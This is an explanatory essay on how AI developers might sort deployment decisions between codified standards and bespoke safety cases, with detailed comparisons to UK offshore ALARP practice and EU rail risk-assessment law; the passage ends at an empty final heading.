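# When an AI release can follow codified standards and when it needs its own risk argument

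## Two ways to justify a deployment

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deploying an AI system as releasing it to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. A large developer makes such decisions all the time, and for each one it needs a reason to believe the risk is acceptable. It can show that it followed written practices that people in the field already accept, or it can argue from evidence that the risk is acceptable for this particular system in this particular use. Aviation, nuclear power and the railways have used both approaches for decades. AI developers are still working out which decisions call for which approach.

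Take two decisions at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. One is to release a minor update to a model that is already running. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company explained that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It also had experts periodically check in depth that the tests measured the right things. The justification for a small update might simply be that the new version passed the same tests as the old one, the same people have access to it, and the old one has run for months without serious trouble.

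The other decision concerns Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026. By August there was preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the level of cyberattack ability that OpenAI calls Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Passing the usual tests would do very little to justify releasing such a model. Someone has to work out what the model could do and in whose hands, then show which safeguards would prevent harm (misuse filters, access limits, monitoring, protection of the model's weights) and why they would hold against a determined attacker. There had been too few earlier releases at that level to derive a rule from them.

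### Forms of deployment

What the developer has to justify depends partly on the form of the deployment. The earliest form is often internal use, when staff use a model before outsiders can. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. It counts a deployment as internal only if nobody outside the company has access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that restriction and counts a model as internally deployed when it does privileged tasks in the lab, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. By that definition, a model on public sale can also have an internal deployment, with risks of its own.

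Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes that company's process, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before it is deployed externally.

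Outside the company, a developer may limit access to a few vetted testers or researchers, or offer general access, which usually means anyone with an account can use the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model. There are many levels of access between closed and open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examines widening access in steps, which lets a developer watch for trouble and adjust its safeguards before the model is fully open. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are published, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the choice of release channel as a safety measure.

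Finally, an update changes or replaces a model that people already use. It is probably the most common deployment decision and the one that seems least like a decision, because the developer mostly has to ask what has changed.

### Codified standards and good practice

A codified standard is a written requirement, fixed before the decision, on what to do or measure. Software for commercial aircraft offers a clean example. The guidelines for it, known as DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical software, and the manufacturer has to produce evidence that it met them. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces this way of working back to accidents: investigators found out what had gone wrong, and the industry wrote down how to prevent a repetition. The obvious weakness is that such rules look to the past. They can still work very well. Rushby would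 like to go beyond guidelines of this type, yet he knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software. (Faulty requirements, handed to the programmers from outside, were another matter.)

Good practice is a wider category that covers the measures competent organisations already use against a well-understood hazard, whether or not a code includes them. In Britain the term carries legal weight because the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, uses it to judge whether companies comply with the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003) allows an unwritten industry custom to qualify if it is well defined and its scope is clear. "Best practice", by contrast, usually means going beyond the legal minimum. A company that follows an Approved Code of Practice, a written code with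 special status, has done enough to comply with the law, but only on the specific matters the code covers. A company that departs from the code and is taken to court must show that it complied in some other way.

AI has few codified standards and little scientific consensus. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most written risk-management requirements for AI predate general-purpose models. The technology also changes too fast for a stable consensus to form.

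### Risk arguments and safety cases

A risk argument is the reasoning and evidence meant to show that the risk of a particular decision is acceptable. It can be a short memo. Its most structured form is the safety case, which dates back to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Safety engineers expect to keep the document up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. They use the term "paper safety" for a case written at the end to approve what already exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes this criticism of some of the current work on AI.

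Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, boil the idea down to a precise claim of what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them. A usable case also needs the conditions under which it holds. Buhl, Sett and colleagues sketch all of this for an imaginary chatbot:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. |
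| Argument | The model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts have named the abilities that would cross a red line, and the model has none of them. |
| Evidence | A report on the risks and how the developer identified them; the experts' reasoning; results of capability tests; a report by outside testers; a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities. |
| Conditions of use | Anyone with a free account can use the model over the internet. An AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of better prompting and tools and for some further training; beyond that, the developer must write a new one. |

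Without the argument, a developer has only test results. If a model fails to plan an attack in a test, that is evidence about those prompts on that day, and a claim about a year of use by strangers requires further reasoning. The sketch also shows where such a case could fail. No capability test can measure a probability of one in ten million, so the case depends almost entirely on whether the experts' list of red lines is complete and whether the testers drew out everything the model can do. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not vouch for it. But a reviewer who has it in writing can find and challenge its weakest step, starting from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

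A codified standard for the same chatbot would be much shorter. It would list the tests to run and the scores the model must stay below to be released. A developer could comply without knowing why those thresholds were chosen, though whoever set them presumably had a reason. Rushby suggests that DO-178C has a sound argument behind it, which informed the committee's deliberations but was left out of the text. On this view, a codified standard rests on an unstated risk argument that experts made once for a whole class of systems. That argument applies to a new system as long as the system resembles the ones they had in mind.

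### Where AI developers combine the two

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It covers all of the developer's most advanced systems, whereas a safety case covers one. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or supply more argument. OpenAI's framework has the levels High and Critical, and a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI wrote the threshold in advance, like a codified standard, but judging whether a particular model's safeguards are sufficient requires a risk argument.

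The combination is still imperfect. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others begin further measures at that point, and Ziosi and colleagues find that many leave no safety margin for errors in the tests. Following a framework also does not prove that a release is safe. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must also explain why following the developer's framework avoids unacceptable risk. Companies have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, presents them as an aspiration, and by November the company included them among its new processes.

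### What each approach offers and costs

Under codified standards, a developer knows in advance what will be enough and can repeat the check for the next update with little effort. Outsiders can also see whether the developer did the work. But standards go out of date, and a company that only has to satisfy a rule has little reason to invent a better safety measure and some reason to look for gaps in the wording.

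A risk argument is tailored to the particular deployment, and the work falls to the people who know the system best, but they are also the people who want to release it. The argument may be long, technical and partly secret. Writing and reviewing it take time and depend heavily on individual judgement, and because each developer picks its own methods, different companies' arguments are hard to compare. A deeper difficulty is that developers most need risk arguments for hazards that nobody yet understands well enough to argue about with confidence.

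### The sorting question

Neither approach works for every decision, so someone has to determine which one each decision needs. That requires settling what the rule for choosing is, who applies it, and how a decision moves from one approach to the other.

A sorting rule is the test that decides whether a decision may rest on codified standards or needs a risk argument. Older industries have long had such rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) repeats an HSE rule based on the size of the risk. If the risk to society is broadly acceptable and no person or group bears a relatively high risk, up-to-date codes and established good practice can be enough. In a middle band, the organisation must go beyond these until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Above that band, it must reduce the risk whatever the cost. HSE's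 *Expert guidance on risk management* tells inspectors what demonstration to look for when the work is so unusual that no good practice exists yet, or when it could end in disaster. Releasing a model like Astra plausibly meets both conditions. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE also takes a precautionary approach, replacing uncertain analysis with conservative assumptions and trusting sound engineering over estimates of how likely a failure is.

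DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a sorting rule for AI on 3 December 2026. The company assesses downloadable weights separately from its hosted service, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. For each of four areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control), it compares the new model with reference models that are already available. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model weaker than the strongest open-weight one is released under ordinary procedures. A model that matches or beats it needs an analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval from an ethics committee. Once a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if it has documented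 a safety margin below those red lines. The lower boundary is based on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other systems already make possible, while the red lines concern absolute risk.

DeepSeek applies the rule itself. The committee has at least seven members, who come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, with outside experts if necessary (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). The company keeps its evaluators organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. Even so, if the evaluators wrongly placed a model in the lowest tier, it would not need the committee's approval. The Ministry of Defence guards against that kind of error earlier. A contractor that believes compliance with existing regulations will be enough must say so in its safety plan, for the ministry to agree, ideally when it bids for the contract.

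Decisions can also change class over time. Under DeepSeek's rule, an ability that needed the committee's approval in spring could pass under ordinary procedures by autumn if a rival published stronger weights, even though the model itself hadn't changed. People may also turn an argument into a written requirement once it has held up often enough, though Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rules. Decisions can move the other way too. HSE warns that good practice may change as knowledge of a hazard grows, so a developer that has relied on the same checks for a year may find that they no longer justify the next release.

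## How the UK offshore industry sorts its safety decisions

Britain's offshore oil and gas operators have had a written framework for sorting safety decisions since 1999. As Terry explains in *The UKOOA Risk Based Decision Framework*, the industry had spent about ten years moving from regulations that prescribed particular measures to regulations that set goals. Each company now had to state its own safety objectives and demonstrate that it had met them. The trade body, then called the UK Offshore Operators Association (UKOOA), wanted a common way to decide how much demonstration a decision needed. Its framework sorts decisions into three contexts, A, B and C, according to how familiar, uncertain and contentious they are.

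The trade body later became Oil & Gas UK and then OEUK. The second issue of the framework, Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), is free to read. A newer issue, OEUK's *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making, Issue 3.1*, costs £250 and keeps the three tiers. The framework is voluntary. Oil & Gas UK expects operators to use it mainly for hard decisions about major accidents, since engineers following an accepted code seldom need help choosing how to make a decision.

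### As low as reasonably practicable

The framework rests on a legal duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about securing the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Under the Court of Appeal's test, a company may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The test deliberately favours safety, so a company may have to adopt a measure even when the sacrifice outweighs the benefit.

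HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously isn't. HSE disregards whether a particular company can afford the measure, because it wants to hold all companies to the same standard.

There is no official formula for "gross", although inspectors of major hazards once had some rough figures. In HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, they compared two amounts:

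proportion factor = cost of the measure per death prevented ÷ value of preventing a death (about £1 million)

If the risk was already close to broadly acceptable, a company could refuse a measure only when the factor exceeded 1, or possibly 2. At the upper limit of tolerable risk, the factor had to be at least 10. Suppose a measure costs £4 million and would prevent, on average, half a death over a platform's remaining life. It would cost £8 million per death prevented, which is a factor of 8. A company near the upper limit would have to adopt the measure, while one whose risk was close to broadly acceptable could probably refuse it.

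The upper limit on tolerable risk, which Oil & Gas UK takes from HSE, is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

HSE settles the great majority of decisions without a calculation, by comparing what a company does with good practice. The operators' framework is meant to identify the decisions for which that comparison is not enough.

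### The three contexts

Oil & Gas UK asks about three factors: the type of activity, the risk and its uncertainty, and the influence of stakeholders, meaning anyone from the workforce and business partners to regulators and the public. For each factor, a set of guide phrases points to a context. In paraphrase, they are:

| Factor | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Normal, well-understood business with clearly defined good practice | New to the company or region, or rarely done; good practice is unclear, or several options satisfy it | An unproven design or application, a prototype or a first use; no good practice covers the whole activity |
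| Risk and uncertainty | Well-understood risks and very little uncertainty | Some uncertainty, but established data and methods can deal with it | Significant uncertainty; unproven data or methods; experts disagree |
| Stakeholder influence | No conflict with company values; no interest from partners and little from the media | No conflict with company values; some partner interest; a few people may object; perhaps local coverage | Possible conflict with company values; significant partner interest; likely objections from pressure groups and hostile national or international coverage |

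The letters mark points on a continuum, so a decision can also be A/B or B/C.

In context A, engineers normally need only follow good practice, such as by designing the pipework to the code. In context B, they follow whatever good practice applies and add an engineering risk assessment, which is a study of the particular installation. It may involve modelling how far a fire would reach, estimating how often a part fails, or comparing the cost of a measure with the deaths it would prevent.

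In one of the guidance's examples, an operator is retiring a platform that also passes fluids between other installations. The operator could route the flow through a new pipeline, a subsea bypass or pipework left on the platform. All three use proven technology, so the operator cannot choose between them on good practice alone and has to compare their risks and costs.

The amount of analysis needed depends on the decision. If engineers can build an area to withstand the largest possible explosion, they don't need to estimate how often one would occur. If that is impracticable, they need the estimate to work out how much protection is enough. Since 2014 Oil & Gas UK has told operators not to weight and combine the results when two techniques give different answers, because the disagreement suggests a fault in the assumptions, the data or the techniques themselves. It tells them to look for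 the fault and, if significant uncertainty remains, take a precautionary approach.

Context C requires good practice, a detailed risk assessment and the precautionary approach, in which conservative assumptions stand in for uncertain analysis. At the highest levels of uncertainty that approach becomes the "precautionary principle". HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, sets two conditions for invoking it, and both must hold:

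- There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. The reason can be empirical evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would come about.
- The likelihood and consequences are so uncertain that nobody can evaluate them with enough confidence to continue the ordinary risk assessment.

A company or regulator can meet the first condition by showing that an activity resembles others with a known, substantial risk, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation. Once both conditions hold, HSE constructs credible scenarios and assumes an answer to the unresolved question. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, HSE assumes that exposure will cause it, which leads to strict controls. Oil & Gas UK wants the scenarios to include the worst case that could realistically happen but exclude hypothetical hazards without evidence.

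The principle can lead an operator to pay for a measure whose cost looks grossly disproportionate, because the risk is too uncertain for the operator to show that leaving the measure out would be acceptable.

### Good practice as a floor

Each context keeps the methods of the earlier ones and adds another. Oil & Gas UK has operators discard any option that falls short of good practice before they compare the rest, so a favourable risk assessment cannot justify it. A risk argument can therefore add to codified standards and other good practice, but it cannot replace them. An operator may depart from good practice only if the result is at least as good, and HSE expects the operator to demonstrate that.

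The rule makes sense because good practice already incorporates a risk assessment. HSE often investigates a hazard in depth to establish good practice, and a company that follows it relies on that work. HSE therefore does not require the company to weigh risk and cost again, though the legal duty remains.

Codes are a less reliable baseline where they do not quite fit the installation. Bunn (2018) warns in *Guidance on ALARP for Major Hazard Facilities* that a code may not define its range of application or explain why it specifies a measure. Often no single code covers a whole offshore installation, so the operator combines several, for pressure vessels, fire protection and so on, and may have to work hard to show that they are suitable as a whole. HSE also cautions that a practice may not be good practice even if the whole industry follows it.

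The same minimum standard protects safeguards already in place. Suppose a fire pump breaks on a platform with two years left to run. A new pump would cost as much as before but have only two years to prevent harm, so the operator might well calculate that the cost of replacing it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Oil & Gas UK calls this "reverse ALARP" and rules it out. Since the operator once installed the pump, good practice is to repair or reinstate it. Without the ban, operators could use the same reasoning to avoid replacing each safeguard that broke on an ageing platform.

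An operator may still remove a safeguard if the reason for it has gone. In one worked case, a platform with no permanent crew had a deluge system, which sprays water over equipment in a fire. Over the years the wells had produced more water and less gas, and the operator had taken some equipment out of service. Fire codes indicated which areas needed deluge, but not how much water the fluids had to contain to be non-flammable. The operator analysed every production scenario, including start-up, using experimental results, and showed that some areas no longer needed the system. Because the hazard had changed, Oil & Gas UK does not count this as reverse ALARP.

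The ban rests on the assumption that whatever an operator once installed was good practice, but some companies install more than good practice requires. HSE allows a company that has voluntarily exceeded good practice to drop back to it. HSE also accepts that a short remaining life can make it unreasonable to add a modern safeguard to an old plant. Taken literally, the industry's rule is therefore stricter on an operator that once fitted an extra valve out of caution than on one that never did. In its withdrawn guidance for major-hazard inspectors, HSE was closer to the industry's position and expected relaxations to be exceptional, for instance when a substance proved far less toxic than people had thought.

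### Two valves

Pressure safety valves open before the pressure in a vessel or pipe becomes dangerous. A platform may have many hundreds of them, and each must be taken ashore for servicing. In the case Oil & Gas UK presents, the average worker's risk of death on the platform was 2 in 10,000 a year. That was below the upper limit, but the operator still had to show that more frequent servicing was not reasonably practicable.

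Good practice gave only rough guidance on intervals. The relevant code allowed one to six years depending on a valve's history, but failure rates differed by a factor of almost 100 between valves handling different fluids. A more detailed published method was impractical for so many valves, so the operator's engineers devised their own. For each valve, they found the longest interval that kept the remaining risk below a company limit. They set the limit so low that reducing the remaining risk further would justify spending less than £100. They then shortened the interval for valves with a poor record and did not lengthen it for valves with no record.

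Overall risk fell because the effort now went to the valves that needed it. Oil & Gas UK places the decision on the border between A and B because a risk assessment set the intervals, but they stayed within good practice and the decision drew no outside interest.

The other case is a more typical B decision. An operator planned to connect a new well to a platform 8 km away through a 6-inch pipeline, and had to decide whether to fit a subsea isolation valve, which can cut off the flow if the pipeline breaks near the platform. The existing risk to an individual was 3 in 10,000 a year. Without the valve, the new pipeline would add 0.4 in 10,000, bringing the total to 3.4 in 10,000, about a third of the limit for workers. The risk was tolerable with or without the valve, so the operator had to fit it unless it could show that this was not reasonably practicable.

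Good practice was inconclusive here too, because some short pipelines in the North Sea had such valves and others did not. The platform already had a similar pipeline without one, and a leak would release little oil. But modelling showed that flames from a leak could initially reach the underside of the crew's refuge and the nearby lifeboats. The engineers then estimated how often such a leak would occur, allowing for the crew's ability to quickly close other valves at the well. Over the life of the pipeline, the cost-benefit analysis still favoured installing the valve. The chosen design included a spare actuator, the device that moves the valve, because replacing one during operations would be expensive.

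### A platform shut down

The last worked case is the only one that Oil & Gas UK places in context C. A gas platform about 20 years old had several corroding caissons, long vertical tubes running from the platform into the sea. If their clamps failed, wave motion could break them quickly. One hung directly above the pipeline that carried gas away from the platform. If it fell and hit the pipeline, the pipeline was expected to rupture and engulf the whole platform in flammable gas. The cloud would last about a minute if the pipeline's isolation valve closed and more than an hour if it did not, and nobody could test that valve.

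The engineers made a low and a high estimate for each step:

- *The caisson falls.* Two of the 12 caissons had failed in 20 years, which gives 1 in 120 a year for each. If ageing had made failure possible only in the last three years, the same two failures give 1 in 18.
- *It hits the pipeline.* A dropped-object analysis gave 17%. That method assumes an object that can enter the water at any angle, though, and this one was already pointing straight at the pipeline, so the high estimate was 100%.
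- *The gas ignites.* If the isolation valve had failed, the chance was between 10% and 100%.

Multiplying these figures, and assuming a failed valve, gives a chance of between 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 18 a year that a fire destroys the platform. For a worker who spends 40% of the year offshore, the low estimate is well within the limit of 1 in 1,000 and the high estimate is more than 20 times over it. Oil & Gas UK accepts a risk as tolerable only if the margin below the limit is significantly larger than the uncertainty, and here the high estimate was about 400 times the low one. The operator judged the risk very likely to be intolerable and shut the platform down.

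Next the operator worked out what would allow a restart. It would inspect the caisson as far as practicable, fit a restraint to catch it, check both frequently, investigate the isolation valve, and plan to remove the caisson. Unless it could be confident that the valve was closed, it would assume that the valve had failed. The engineers gave the inspection and the restraint a 10% chance of failure each and treated them as independent, which cut the calculated risk a hundredfold. The assumption of independence is somewhat doubtful, because if the inspectors wrongly passed weak steel as sound, a restraint fixed to that steel might fail too. The operator had also planned maintenance work that would raise the number of people on site from 76 to 300. Even with the full reduction, the risk to that larger group with a failed valve stayed above the company's own threshold for reporting to senior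 management.

### Who sorts, and on what grounds

The three factors can point to different decision types, and Oil & Gas UK gives no rule for when they do. In the isolation-valve case, partners took a high interest in the decision, which points towards type C under the guide phrases, but it stayed in type B. The caisson was familiar equipment on a platform that had run for two decades, which points away from C, but uncertainty and the scale of the possible disaster were enough to put it there. Judging by these two cases, uncertainty counts for more than outside interest, though this is not stated. Terry promises a consistent process, but it may not produce consistent decisions. He admits that decisions do not always fall neatly into one type and asks operators to record why they chose the one they did.

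The operator also sorts its own decisions. HSE holds whoever creates a risk primarily responsible for managing it. But an operator that puts a decision in context A avoids the cost of a study that might have shown the decision belonged in B. Such mistakes could easily go unnoticed, because most decisions really are routine. In Terry's example of the measures taken against explosions on one platform, a dozen were type A, two were borderline, four were type B and none was type C.

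There are some checks on these decisions. Terry wants the decisions nearer to C to go to more senior managers, although this helps only after someone has recognised that they are nearer to C. Oil & Gas UK asks operators to record why they adopt or reject each option. HSE can reject a safety case for a new design or prevent further work. Independent verification bodies also examine safety-critical equipment, but HSE (2025) found that offshore operators had not always told the verifiers about critical anomalies. It also found that the verifiers often confirmed only that checks had taken place, without establishing that the equipment was still in good condition.

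The stakeholder factor is the hardest to defend, because likely protests or national press coverage can push a decision into a stricter context even when the hazard is unchanged. Bunn would typically put a gas pipeline in a remote area in context A and one near a town in B, and would consider C where public or environmental risk is especially sensitive. Part of that shift reflects the hazard, since more people live near the pipe, and the rest reflects the expected public and press reaction.

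There are decent reasons to take notice of public concerns. HSE regards a loss of public confidence in safety arrangements as a harm in its own right, and it recommends consulting people from a wide range of disciplines and interests, who may spot hazards that the experts have overlooked. But HSE also warns against regulating "slavishly" in response to alarm that may pass. When companies judge gross disproportion, HSE requires them to allow for society's particular aversion to accidents that kill many people at once. They need to consider other public concerns only where regulations or official guidance call for it, though the industry's framework goes further.

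The 2014 revision made the stakeholder factor harder to justify. In the 1999 version, a controversial decision led to consultation and an appeal to company and societal values, which addressed the controversy. The revised framework keeps controversy as a reason for context C, but the characteristic response is now precaution, which replaces uncertain analysis with conservative assumptions. That response doesn't fit a hazard that engineers understand well and the public simply dislikes. Oil & Gas UK says only that the process is likely to become more rigorous or more conservative. Hazards that attract no attention don't get this extra rigour or caution. For example, pressure groups don't campaign about corroded drain tubes, so the caisson decision reached context C only because the operator doubted its own data.

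## How European rail law decides which changes need a full risk assessment

European rail law sorts changes by a binding rule, whereas the offshore framework is voluntary. The rail rule also takes no account of public controversy, which can move an offshore decision into a stricter class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to anyone who wants to change the railway, usually a train operator, a track owner, a maintenance company or a manufacturer, and calls them "the proposer". The proposer must first decide whether the change is significant. If it is, the proposer must examine the hazards, show why the risk from each is acceptable, and have an independent body assess the work.

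The Commission wanted a common method partly because it saw countries' different ways of demonstrating safety as an obstacle to opening up the rail market. Under a common method, one country can accept an assessment made in another.

### The significance test

A change can be technical (new trains), operational (new rules for running them) or organisational (a reorganisation that could affect operations or maintenance). If the change has no impact on safety, the proposer doesn't need to do a full risk assessment. If it does affect safety, and no national rule defines what counts as significant, the proposer uses expert judgement to decide whether the change is significant, based on six criteria.

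Suppose a track owner wants to modernise a level crossing. At present the barriers close when a train passes a fixed point, so road users wait longer for slow trains than for fast ones. A new computer would measure each train's speed and close the barriers 30 seconds before the train arrives. The table applies the European Commission's criteria to this case.

| Criterion | What the proposer considers | At the crossing |
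|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for protection outside it | The barriers close late and a train hits a bus |
| Novelty | What is new to the rail sector or to the company | A few foreign railways use the technology, but this company never has |
| Complexity | How complex the change is | The computer has to work with track sensors and signalling |
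| Monitoring | Whether the company would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and intervene | The computer logs every closure, so this is a minor concern |
| Reversibility | Whether the company would be unable to go back to the old system | The company will scrap the old controls, so going back would take months |
| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes to the same system that the company did not judge significant | There have been three in four years |

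The regulation has no weights, pass mark or rule for combining the answers. Here the possible deaths, the company's inexperience and the difficulty of reversing the change would make it hard to defend skipping a full risk assessment. A company determined to skip it could still emphasise the good monitoring and describe the job as swapping one box for another.

Monitoring and reversibility concern what happens after the decision. A company can accept more uncertainty about a change if it would soon notice a problem and could restore the old system. Neither criterion has an equivalent among the offshore guide phrases.

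If the company decides that the change is not significant, it must document the decision and still manage the risk, but it can use its own safety method. The Office of Rail and Road's *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2018), the British regulator's guidance, notes that domestic law requires a suitable and sufficient risk assessment in any case. The regulator strongly recommends using the European process even for these changes, although the company may then leave out the independent assessment.

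### Why small changes count together

Without the additionality criterion, a company could divide a large change into small ones, exempt each one and never carry out a full assessment. The same thing could happen unintentionally, as a system gradually drifts away from the version last assessed.

The European Commission therefore has the proposer consider all safety-related changes made to the same part of the railway since the regulation entered into force or since the company last applied the full process, whichever is later. A full assessment in effect restarts this period, because it covers the system with all the earlier changes in it.

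Suppose the company in the example raised the speed limit at the crossing from 100 to 120 km/h four years ago, added more trains two years ago, and last year stopped posting an attendant there at busy times. It may have had decent reasons to call each change insignificant, but together they mean that the crossing now has faster and more frequent trains and no attendant at busy times. The company must judge the new computer together with all three changes. Even a much simpler job, such as replacing a barrier motor, could make the combined changes significant.

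The criterion has some gaps. It adds up past changes, so by the time the total becomes significant, the earlier changes are already in use. The total also depends on where the company draws the boundary of "the same part of the system". A company could treat the speed limit as part of the whole line and the attendant as part of the crossing, and never add the two changes together. The company can also only count changes that somebody recorded.

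### Three ways to accept a risk

In the full process, the proposer first defines the system, then searches for all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters them in a hazard record. Experts may set aside a hazard if its risk is so small that another safety measure would be unreasonable. They must justify this and ensure that the combined risk from all such hazards stays below a defined share of the overall risk.

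For the remaining hazards, the European Commission lets the proposer choose among three "risk acceptance principles": applying a code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. The proposer can use different principles for different hazards, and the assessor may not impose one. Even a significant change can therefore rely on codified standards. If codes of practice cover every hazard, the proposer only has to identify the hazards, check and record the codes, document the process and obtain the independent assessment.

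A code of practice, meaning a codified standard for controlling particular hazards, has to meet three conditions:

- The rail sector widely recognises it, or else the proposer justifies it and the assessor accepts it.
- It is relevant to the hazard in this particular system. Successful use in similar cases is enough to show this.
- Assessors can obtain it on request.

The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis. At the crossing, an electrical code might deal with the danger of the new equipment shocking a maintenance worker. As in the offshore rules, a company that departs from a code must demonstrate at least the same level of safety. If the code cannot make the risk acceptable, the company must use one of the other two principles to find additional measures.

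Comparison with a reference system avoids the need to say how large a risk is. The company shows instead that the risk is no greater than one that people already accept, and it can take its safety requirements from the older system's safety analyses or safety record. This works only if the two systems are really alike, so there are four conditions here:

- The reference system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place.
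- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its physical environment is similar.

The reference system must also still qualify for approval. A crossing from the 1960s may have no recorded accidents and still fall short of what authorities now require. Without this condition, companies could keep copying designs that no authority would approve today.

A car could also get trapped between the barriers. To assess this danger, the company could compare the new crossing with one of its others that has the same barriers and road layout. But if a nearby junction makes traffic queue across the rails only at the new crossing, the company must show that the new crossing is at least as safe despite this difference, using a second reference system or one of the other principles. If it can't, it has to add a safety measure, such as a detector that stops trains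 when a vehicle is on the rails.

Explicit risk estimation is for hazards that neither codes nor reference systems cover. In the example, the computer might underestimate a train's speed and close the barriers too late. The foreign railways that use the technology run slower trains, so they are a poor comparison, and the company needs its own risk argument. It may estimate the risk in numbers or in words. The method has to reflect all the ways in which the system operates, and minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. The offshore caisson calculation would probably not have met this last requirement, because its estimates differed widely.

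For technical failures there is also a numerical criterion. In the 2013 text, it applied to any function whose failure could directly cause a catastrophe, which included accidents with deaths. The company did not have to reduce the risk further if the function failed at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136 replaced this with two targets:

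| Accident that the failure could directly cause | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: typically affects a large number of people and causes multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ per operating hour |
| Critical: typically affects a very small number of people and causes at least one death | 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, or once in about 1,100 years |

The amendment also renamed the criteria "harmonised design targets". The Office of Rail and Road explains that the new name distinguishes between accepting risks from technical systems and accepting operational risks or the railway's overall risk. According to the European Union Agency for Railways, the targets should help countries recognise each other's technical systems.

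If the company plans for a train hitting a car, it may allow the computer to fail 100 times as often as if it plans for a train hitting a full bus. Nobody could confirm either failure rate by watching the crossing for a few years, so the company would have to rely mostly on an analysis of the design. Even a reliable computer wouldn't prevent accidents caused by people driving around the barriers.

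### The independent assessor

The proposer normally appoints its own assessment body, and should do so early. This body can be an outside company, the national safety authority or an independent unit inside the proposer's organisation, but it must be accredited or officially recognised. The European Commission gives it three tasks: to understand the change thoroughly, to assess the proposer's safety and quality processes unless someone has already certified them, and to assess how the proposer applied them to this change.

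The assessor then writes a safety assessment report, which must include the assessment plan, the scope and limits of the work, the results, any breaches of the regulation and the assessor's recommendations, and the conclusions. The proposer decides whether and how to act on the conclusions, but must justify any disagreement in writing. Finally, the proposer declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

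A second assessor cannot question the first assessor's report when the same system goes into use elsewhere under the same conditions and equivalent acceptance criteria. A safety authority cannot ask for more checks or analysis unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. These limits prevent duplicate work, but they also allow a weak report to be reused elsewhere.

CER, an association of European railways, has complained that assessors' reports often concentrate on whether the proposer followed the method and pay too little attention to the results (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025, *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*). CER suspects that assessors do this to avoid responsibility for the outcome. It would like them to judge the identified risks and the chosen safety measures too. At the crossing, an assessor could then ask why the company had planned for a car and not a bus.

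### How companies avoid the full process

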